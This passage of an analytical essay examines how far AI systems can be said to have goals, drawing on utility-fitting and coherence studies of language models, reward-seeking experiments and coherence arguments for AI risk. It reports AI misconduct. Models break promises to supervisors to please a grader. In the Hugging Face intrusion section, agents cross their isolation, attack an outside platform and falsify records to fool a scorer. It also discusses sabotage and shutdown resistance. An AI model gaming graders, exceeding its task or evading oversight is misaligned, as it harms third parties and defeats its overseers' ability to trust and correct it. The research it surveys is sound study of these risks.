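Prospect theory keeps 66 per cent of its fitted completeness, expected utility 85 per cent and disappointment aversion 3 per cent. Judged by their equations, the theories that fit better exclude less. With the literature's parameters this trade-off disappears, because prospect theory predicts best and no other theory is more restrictive. (The comparison with expected utility depends partly on how Einsiedler combines the restrictiveness of the equations with that of the parameters.)

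This is evidence that prospect theory has content, but most of that content comes from the added premise about its parameters, which can be wrong. When Einsiedler repeated the exercise for gambles that lose money, prospect theory had a completeness of −0.293 (worse than guessing the midpoint) with parameters from the literature on losses, and 0.980 with parameters fitted to the data.

### Choosing the possible data

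All of these measures depend on which data we count as possible and how we weight them. Fudenberg and colleagues say that no single set of eligible data is correct. They weight all eligible data equally, partly so that nobody can choose a distribution to favour a particular theory. They acknowledge that this is a principle of indifference. The principle has the same weakness here as in arguments that count possible AI goals.

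The choice sometimes makes little difference. When Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the requirement that people value better gambles more highly, prospect theory's restrictiveness changed only from 0.28 to 0.29. In 100 trials with slightly unequal weights, it stayed between 0.27 and 0.32. But it rose to 0.57 for a set of gambles with three possible prizes, and to 0.83 for one with six. How flexible prospect theory is therefore depends on which gambles it is applied to.

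In the two-room example, a theory's score can depend heavily on which policies we count. Suppose we also count policies that behave differently on odd and even steps. The robot now has four situations to respond to instead of two, so there are 16 policies. Reward that depends only on the room still makes just two of them uniquely optimal. If the robot goes to A and stays there, that theory now scores 7/8 instead of 1/2, although neither the theory nor the robot's behaviour has changed. Adding more policies that nobody expected the robot to follow could raise the score further. The theory that the robot maximises some utility function over histories would still score 0.

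## What experiments and incidents show about the goals of AI systems

Researchers have described language models as having values, seeking reward and wanting to cheat. These descriptions need a check that the models could have behaved in ways that contradicted them. Economists make the same check when they confirm that a shopper could have failed a test before giving her credit for passing it.

### Utility functions fitted to forced choices

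Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented two outcomes at a time and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. Because the answer can depend on which option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

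They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The function gives each outcome x an average utility m(x) and a variance v(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m(x)-m(y)}{\sqrt{v(x)+v(y)}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half if the two averages are equal, and it approaches 1 as x's lead grows.

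This description could have failed, because a model that answered at random would produce cycles in about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes (two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circular). For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models. The description is also compact, since the function needs only 1,000 numbers to cover the 124,750 pairs that the 500 outcomes form.

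A consistent ranking is still weak evidence of a goal. If a program always picked the shorter of two sentences describing outcomes, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function that favours short sentences would predict them perfectly. But those choices would not show that the program wanted the outcomes it picked.

Mazeika and colleagues ran further tests that such a program would fail. In one, they offered lotteries such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. An expected utility maximiser values this lottery at the average of the values it gives the two prizes. The program would rank the lottery below both prizes, because the lottery takes longer to describe. The larger the model, the closer its utilities for lotteries came to the average. This also held when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, for instance when comparing a Democratic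 victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

In another test, models ranked situations that could lead to good or bad results with stated probabilities. Larger models tended to value a situation by its likely results. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so their method doesn't produce it from just any set of answers. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

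These results are good evidence that the rankings reflect what the sentences mean. They are less informative about whether the models are goal-directed, because a model can answer a question about a fire without making anything happen. A model's answers may also conflict. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may answer that it has no such preference when asked directly. We can't tell from conversation alone which answer would guide its actions.

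The fitted utilities are relevant to Bostrom's list of things useful for most goals. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion and to having their preferences reversed. The second finding fits his claim that agents will protect their goals, though the researchers say it doesn't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Making one option better

Someone who prefers an apple to a pear should also prefer a better apple to the same pear. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle in *Incoherent Values* to test whether models' preferences extend to new options. They call preferences coherent if they extend in this way, which is a stricter standard than having a utility function that fits a fixed list of options.

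They took 100 of the outcomes from the earlier study and had a language model write three worse versions and three better versions of each. They then compared all seven versions with each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If p₁ is how often a model chooses the worst version over a given statement, and p₇ how often it chooses the best, the model passes when

$$p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_7$$

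A single reversal counts as a failure. The pass rate averaged 59.5 per cent across 16 model configurations, ranging from 10.1 per cent for a model that had only learned to predict text to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on.

When the models chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the options. In the starkest failures, then, a model prefers the better version to the worse one, the worse one to some other statement, and that statement to the better version.

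This result and the finding that cycles are rare can both be true, because the two tests measure different things. Each sequence of seven versions has six steps, and if each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a reversal, about 60 per cent of sequences would pass. The versions also differ only slightly, whereas three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 usually differ much more. Both studies are compatible with models whose choices follow a rough ranking that is unreliable for close comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues found that, for about 95 per cent of the outcomes, knowing which version a model was offered helped to predict its choices.

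The studies disagree more clearly about size. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency improved as models grew. In the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model did best:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning (%) | Pass rate with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning helped all three of these models but lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make the small ones more consistent. They report that models did worst on personal freedom and religion, though only three of the 100 outcomes concerned personal freedom and only one religion.

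The test is strict about reversals, but a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass, because its choices would never move in the wrong direction. Rejecting them all may be sensible, since no improvement to a pet parrot outweighs saving someone's life, but it means the model had no chance to contradict itself. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its choices varied little between versions. With reasoning on, it showed a statistically reliable trend in 58 per cent of sequences, compared with 87 per cent for the text-prediction model that came last. Some of Opus 4.6's apparent consistency may therefore come from comparisons that were too easy.

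### Budgets and wording

Economists have given language models budgets to divide between goods, and used Afriat's theorem to test whether any utility function fits the models' purchases. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a GPT model's choices were more consistent than those of human subjects, but became less consistent when they worded the choices differently.

A theorist could restore consistency by treating the two wordings as different options, just as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying home. The utility function would then make no predictions about untried wordings. We can say that a model wants the goods themselves only if we assume that wording shouldn't matter, and the experiment undermines that assumption.

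Averaging a model's answers can hide whether they depend on the content of the options. Suppose a model always replies "A" when asked to choose between two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, so this model would appear to choose each outcome half the time and to be indifferent between all of them. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits these averages perfectly, even though the model chooses only by position. Their separate measure of decisiveness would expose this extreme case, but milder sensitivity to wording would look like ordinary randomness in the model's preferences.

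Ajayi and colleagues' models usually chose decisively in each comparison, but their choices were inconsistent with one another. The researchers suspect that the models respond to the particular framing of each comparison.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model that keeps making the same mistake looks more like one with a wrong goal than a model that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how advanced systems are likely to fail. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

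$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error.

Researchers tested models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors varied more.

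The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Separately, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a function's minimum. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

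Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their conclusion would have been weaker if longer reasoning had made errors more consistent. The results for larger models on easy questions do partly count against it.

One objection is that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in decision theory. A shopper with circular preferences who always makes the same three choices has zero error-incoherence if those choices are mistakes, because her choices never vary. Conversely, a coherent agent that is indifferent between two options may not always choose the same one.

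Nor does variance rule out a wrong goal. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and we measure error as the squared distance from the correct one, which is one of the measures the researchers used:

| How the system answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of the three wrong answers at random | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
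| Picks one of all four answers at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Is right 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The second system might be a saboteur that always avoids the right answer but varies its wrong ones. The fourth might be a saboteur that acts only one time in a hundred. If a system gives the same wrong answer a fraction e of the time and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence is 1 − e, so the rarer the sabotage, the more it looks like an accident. We can infer from scattered errors that a system has no stable goal only if we assume that a stable goal would produce the same answer to the same question every time.

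Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a known correct answer, and they believe the training objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, which is the case that most concerns researchers who fear misaligned goals.

The distinction between bias and variance is still useful in practice. Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Engineers can therefore reduce scattered errors by repeating a task, unless the system's actions are irreversible.

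### Giving rival goals different predictions

Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and it learned to run to the right. During training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predicted the same behaviour, but they predict different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied the same idea to language models. During training, an automated *grader* scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves just like one trying to do what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

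Telling a model in its instructions what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise this as a test. In one example, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards completing tasks by any means, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted, but not how AI systems behave, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

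Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although completing the task meant using it. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version | Broke promise if grader rewards completion (%) | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference |
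|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The difference would have been negative if the model had followed the leadership, and close to zero if it had ignored both. Because the result could have been different, the experiment is a much better test of a goal than finding a utility function that fits a model's past choices. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it keep its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, which tempted the models to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

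The researchers had to change a model's beliefs about both authorities at once, because changing beliefs about only one had given misleading results in earlier trials. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain programming style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed as much as if its goal had been to please European lawmakers.

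Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming problems, it identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, and point out that it had still moved towards users compared with the original model. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

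The experiments also used matters of style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of o3's training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership or European law. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts between two of the others. If later versions had merely become better at absorbing the documents, we would expect them to respond more strongly to all the authorities.

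The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. The average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, the difference rose from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, so a failure to find any difference might mean only that a model hadn't absorbed the beliefs. The method is therefore better at confirming reward-seeking than at ruling it out. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in other ways, and the evidence about how reward-seeking develops comes from one training run.

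Even a large difference doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. It might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified before it can pursue another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Telling these motives apart would take further experiments in which each would lead to different behaviour.

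### The Hugging Face intrusion

Unplanned incidents can also provide evidence about goals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

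According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, which the test's designers hadn't planned, and these agents looked for ways to cheat.

METR concludes that the agents' main aim in attacking Hugging Face was to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A wish to steal answers doesn't explain the attack, because the agents had found an illegitimate way to produce the answers days earlier and could have submitted them then. They carried on because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers.

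The agents wrongly believed that the scorer made this check. OpenAI's version didn't, and it would have given full marks to the answers they already had. Dennett's rules require a special explanation for a false belief, and here the explanation is that the agents had read a paper describing the test and inferred the check from it. An observer who knew what they had read could have predicted that they would keep looking for a way round the check.

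METR also had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

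Most agents received several labels, so the table doesn't show which motive mattered most. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labelled about 60 per cent as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent as trying to find solutions or records. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents' treatment of one another counts against the idea that each was simply trying to maximise its own score. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered to run experiments that would probably make them fail. But several of these volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing. Another agent removed a risky experiment minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration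 in some cases. Their apparent altruism might therefore be a learned habit of cooperating with whoever asks.

The agents hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

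### Testing whether a motive is real

If an agent has a certain motive, changing its beliefs about how to satisfy that motive should change what it does. We can't derive such a prediction from a description chosen afterwards to fit the agent's behaviour. For the Hugging Face agents, the obvious experiment is to repeat the test and convincingly tell them that the scorer looks only at answers. If they wanted to get past the scorer, they should submit the answers they have and not attack Hugging Face. If they attacked it anyway, a desire for access or a habit of joining other agents would be a better explanation.

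METR couldn't run this experiment. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances. Something like this test did occur naturally during the incident. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its task, and it seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have just run out of time.

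The agents' written reasoning is useful but inconclusive evidence. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs it never writes down, and that what it writes often doesn't match its final action. But the Hugging Face agents tried to falsify the record of their actions to deceive the scorer, and showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. This makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning for the scorer's benefit.

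METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and label it. The same model had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing, but METR had no time to check the labels in detail. The figures for the agents' motives therefore depend partly on how one AI system interpreted the records. Researchers could test that interpretation by asking people to label a sample of the same records without seeing the model's answers.

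## Whether coherence arguments give reason to expect dangerous AI

Years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several writers predicted that advanced AI systems would pursue goals their makers didn't intend. One of their arguments starts with the sure losses that incoherent agents risk:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, so they will be representable as maximising expected utility.
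2. Anything representable in this way is goal-directed.
3. Goal-directed systems with almost any goal will seek power and resources, and resist shutdown.
4. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be dangerous unless their goals closely match ours.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley disputes the inference in line 1 and says that these writers typically go on to the later steps. Line 3, like the power-seeking theorems, depends on how we count goals.

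Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of line 1 is more cautious. He argues that strong enough optimisation will remove any dominated behaviour when a better alternative takes little computation to find. If people can work out that highly optimised agents are making such a mistake, the process that produced those agents should already have corrected it. So we shouldn't expect to "predict, in advance, any coherence violation in their behavior". This is a claim about how highly optimised agents will look to us, and he allows that a cognitively powerful agent might not be optimised enough for it to hold.

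### From maximising utility to having goals

Rohin Shah rejects line 2. Every policy maximises some utility function over histories, so any system can be represented as maximising expected utility, even a robot that only twitches. One such robot might have motors wired to a random number generator, while another might be highly intelligent and want to twitch as much as possible in the long run. They may move in the same way today, but only the intelligent one has a reason to collect spare parts and stop people from switching it off. Shah agrees that the intelligent one would be a threat.

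He also imagines a world without chance that an AI system can predict perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But in that world the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitivity, and transitivity doesn't imply that the system will kill everyone. The danger depends on which outcomes the system ranks highest, and the axioms don't restrict that.

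Shah thinks the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than theorems, but he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He later said that deep reinforcement learning would probably produce strongly goal-directed systems.

Vanessa Kosoy accepts Shah's mathematics but thinks he misread Yudkowsky. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky claims only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximisation is the right way to model it. The twitching robot is no counterexample, because it has no goals. But this claim gives us no reason to expect AI systems to have goals, so Kosoy argues for that separately. Protecting people from dangerous AI systems may require other AI systems that can make sophisticated long-term plans in the physical world, and Kosoy considers this ability goal-directed almost by definition.

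Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes without trying to acquire anything. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a model that its programmers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently good model will imply that resources are useful. But a system can represent the fact that money helps with most projects and still return the plan its user asked for. Kosoy has a better reply to the suggestion that people could stay safe by carrying out the plans themselves. If they follow a plan they can't understand, they are only extending the AI system's reach.

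### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication, when probability is what matters. Even if coherence excludes no behaviour, it can make some behaviours much more common than others.

Grace argues that a system can look coherent and still be under pressure to change. Someone might object that if every system already looks coherent, none is under any such pressure. In reply, she imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

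She applies this to an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for a membership with morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases, or that it enjoys agreeing to things. But if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, then both the program and its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Incoherent systems may also lose out to coherent competitors.

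Grace expects such changes to be small. A creature that values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than start to value one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less, and so pursue roughly its old aims more effectively. On this view, pressure towards coherence rarely produces anything like the twitching robot.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Shah's construction makes coherence irrelevant. But it assumes, as Grace says, that the system starts with fairly ordinary preferences. She also concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It has not made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. One reader added that a simple workaround for a particular money pump would relieve the pressure without any wider change. Thornley's rule of refusing any option worse than one already turned down could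 be such a workaround.

In the discussion that followed, Grace and Shah came close to agreeing. Shah accepted that pressure towards coherence could turn a system with weak, conflicting goals into one that pursues its goals strongly. But he doubted that being intelligent implies having any goals, and gave expert systems and GPT-3 as examples of programs that might have none. Grace thought the pressure probably disappears in systems with no goals. So line 2 contains two claims, that advanced AI systems will have at least weak goals and that weak goals will become strong ones, and Grace's argument supports only the second.

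### What it takes for a real agent to be a maximiser

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks Grace's argument leaves out what it would mean for a real system to be an expected utility maximiser. In his view, we need to know this before asking whether AI systems will become maximisers.

Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if her preferences are over states, such as where she is and how much money she has, but if they are over whole histories, she may have wanted a round trip. Yudkowsky uses a trip like this as an example of incoherence, so he seems to have preferences over states in mind. But Ngo points out that many reasonable goals aren't about any single state. An author might want somebody to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and the world in the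 final year might contain no record of whether anyone had. A musician might want to play a whole song, not just to play the last note while falsely believing he has played the rest.

Restricting preferences to states doesn't fully solve the problem either. The traveller comes home slightly older and with new memories, so she never returns to exactly the same state. We also have to guess what she believed, and any finite series of choices looks sensible under some strange prior. Ngo concludes that a non-trivial version of coherence has to ignore differences that people consider unimportant and assume reasonable beliefs, which are judgements that don't follow from any theorem.

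One reader proposed using the processes that produce agents to limit what counts as a distinct outcome. We could count two histories as the same outcome if no designer, training process or other optimiser in our world would be likely to distinguish them. Nobody cares exactly how a robot twitches, so no utility function could favour one random sequence of twitches over another. We could still represent the robot as indifferent between sequences, but not as pursuing its own. This limit is sensible, and it resembles Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart, with designers' interests replacing reasons for preference. Ngo answered that once we rely on facts about what designers want, coherence arguments don't help very much.

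Ngo compares expected utility to health points in a video game, a number that falls when a character is hurt until the character dies at zero. Health points are related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them. But if doctors tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, they would lose sight of cells and metabolism. Another participant replied that it would be a great advance to prove that the best way to prioritise patients uses such a number, even if nobody had defined "damage" precisely. Ngo agreed that such a proof might help with triage, but not with building livers.

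The comparison suggests that how much theory we need depends on what we want to predict. We need to know what an AI system's preferences consist of if we are designing its motives, but not if we only want to know whether it will break a promise to please a grader. For that, we can change what it believes about the grader and observe what it does, as Højmark and colleagues did.

### Whether training supplies the missing premise

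In 2026, a commenter on Shah's post argued that the objection had always missed the point, because almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go in circles. The commenter said that evolution did the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. A system could in principle have an overwhelming preference for some arbitrary history of circular trades, but reinforcement learning would remove it. The commenter cited the agents that got into Hugging Face, and said that acting on arbitrary preferences would have made them too incoherent to succeed.

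According to one reply, the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, for a reason that still has to be given. The second is that a highly competent agent will seek power and resist shutdown if outcomes matter to it. Shah's point was that the argument needs both parts. According to the reply, training can supply the missing reason, especially *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's final answers. This is an argument for the first part, so it doesn't show that the first part was unnecessary.

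It also matters whose standard of success we use. Yudkowsky's argument usually starts from an agent that does well by its own preferences. If success instead means doing well on a test of future outcomes, we can derive goal-directedness, but only because the definition already includes it. The reply does predict that powerful AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes, but no theorem guarantees this, so people trying to make such systems safe may be able to avoid it.

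The reply is right, because reinforcement learning trains an agent out of running in circles only when circling reduces its reward. The commenter's own example shows this. Commenting on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they recall a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on part of every lap.

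Training therefore favours behaviour that makes sense by the grader's standard. If the grader checks only whether a piece of software works, training favours whatever gets it to work, but if the grader also checks whether the system asked permission, training favours asking. OpenAI has tested whether models stay open to correction during long, complex decisions, and is studying whether reinforcing traits like this one improves their behaviour more broadly. So the premise that training makes outcomes matter depends partly on what developers choose to reward.

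The intrusion is good evidence that some trained agents pursue results despite many obstacles, since they kept working on the scorer for days. It is weaker evidence for the commenter's explanation. Hardly anyone expected the agents to have overwhelming preferences about arbitrary histories, so ruling this out adds little support. Learned habits, such as cooperating with any agent that asked for help, were a more plausible alternative, and training could have produced those too.

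### How traits spread during training

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* states the missing premise directly. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it strengthens the kinds of reasoning that are good at achieving outcomes, and in capable models such reasoning tends to lead to aims like acquiring resources. Researchers have begun to test arguments of this kind with the *Price equation*, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level T is

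$$\Delta T=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar w}$$

Here s is how strongly an attempt at a task shows the trait, w is how much training favours that attempt, and w̄ is the average of w.

Suppose a model thinks about what its grader wants in 20 per cent of its attempts, and succeeds in 80 per cent of those attempts and 50 per cent of the others. If training weights each kind of attempt by its success rate, the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader rises to 0.16/0.56, or about 29 per cent, after one round. If both kinds succeeded equally often, the share would stay at 20 per cent.

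*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. The researchers added a trait correlated with quality, and varied both the strength of the correlation and how common the trait was at first. The Price equation tracked the trait's level closely. If no action displayed the trait, its level couldn't change, however useful the trait might have been.

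A system could therefore come to care about outcomes that nobody meant to reward, if caring about them goes along with success. But the result also limits the claim that training removes strange preferences. Suppose two warehouse robots deliver boxes, but one would stop if a worker pressed the off switch and the other would resist. If nobody presses the switch during training, they earn the same reward. Training could still favour one of them through some other trait linked to resistance, but it can't select directly on a response that neither robot has shown.

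Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers, who also include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

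A simplified calculation shows why variety in training tasks might matter. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, and each successful use of a habit increases its weight by 1 per cent. With only one kind of task, a habit specific to that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards both grow about 21,000-fold, so whichever started with more weight still has more at the end. With ten kinds of task, each specific habit is used in only 100 steps and grows 2.7-fold, while the general habit is still used in all 1,000. The general habit can then end up with more weight than the specific habits even if it started with thousands of times less.

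An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied training has to be for it to win. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

These models assume that strengthening a general habit in one environment strengthens it in others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments but isn't reward-seeking. So the models give a reason to expect general habits, but not dangerous ones unless those help more, or transfer better, than the alternatives. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, uses the same framework to distinguish training that changes what a model does from training that changes its motives, and urges humility about predicting the effects on motives.

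The experiments so far don't all agree. Meinke (2026), one of van der Weij's co-authors, argues in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking, meaning they reason about what will earn a high reward and act on it. Meinke contrasts this with *reward hacking*, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A program playing a boat-racing game did this by spinning its boat in circles, though it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may solve a problem honestly because it expects the grader to catch cheating. Meinke thinks the Hugging Face agents must have generalised from pursuing reward, since nobody had rewarded them during training for breaking into a company.

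But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The model may not have absorbed the beliefs it was taught, but the result still counts against the view that any such training is enough to produce the effect. The premise that outcomes matter to trained systems has fairly good support for some of OpenAI's models, but whether it holds for a given model seems to depend on how developers train it.

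Even where the premise holds, it doesn't settle which outcomes the system cares about or how far ahead it looks. A system usually gets its score soon after it finishes the work. An agent that cares only about its score may do serious harm to get it, but has little use for power it could exercise only years later. The theorem about avoiding shutdown assumes an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. To conclude that a reward-seeking system would permanently disempower humans, we need a further reason to think that its goals extend that far ahead, or that controlling its reward would require taking control from people.

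### The charge that the case for doom is unfalsifiable

The case for expecting catastrophe rests on more than coherence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In their essay criticizing the book, Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the company Mechanize, object that this theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence, and that its defenders have always found it compatible with new evidence.

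Barnett and colleagues' main example is the book's treatment of friendly chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its real motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument would apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be generous, or she might be planning to poison everyone, but they say we shouldn't take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

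Both sides have a point. If a chatbot would sound friendly whatever its motives, its friendliness doesn't change the odds that its motives are bad. For the colleague, we estimate those odds from long experience of people, very few of whom are poisoners. For AI systems, Yudkowsky and Soares base the odds on the claim that most goals that could lead a system to act friendly would turn out badly. This is a counting argument, so it needs a premise about which of those goals training favours.

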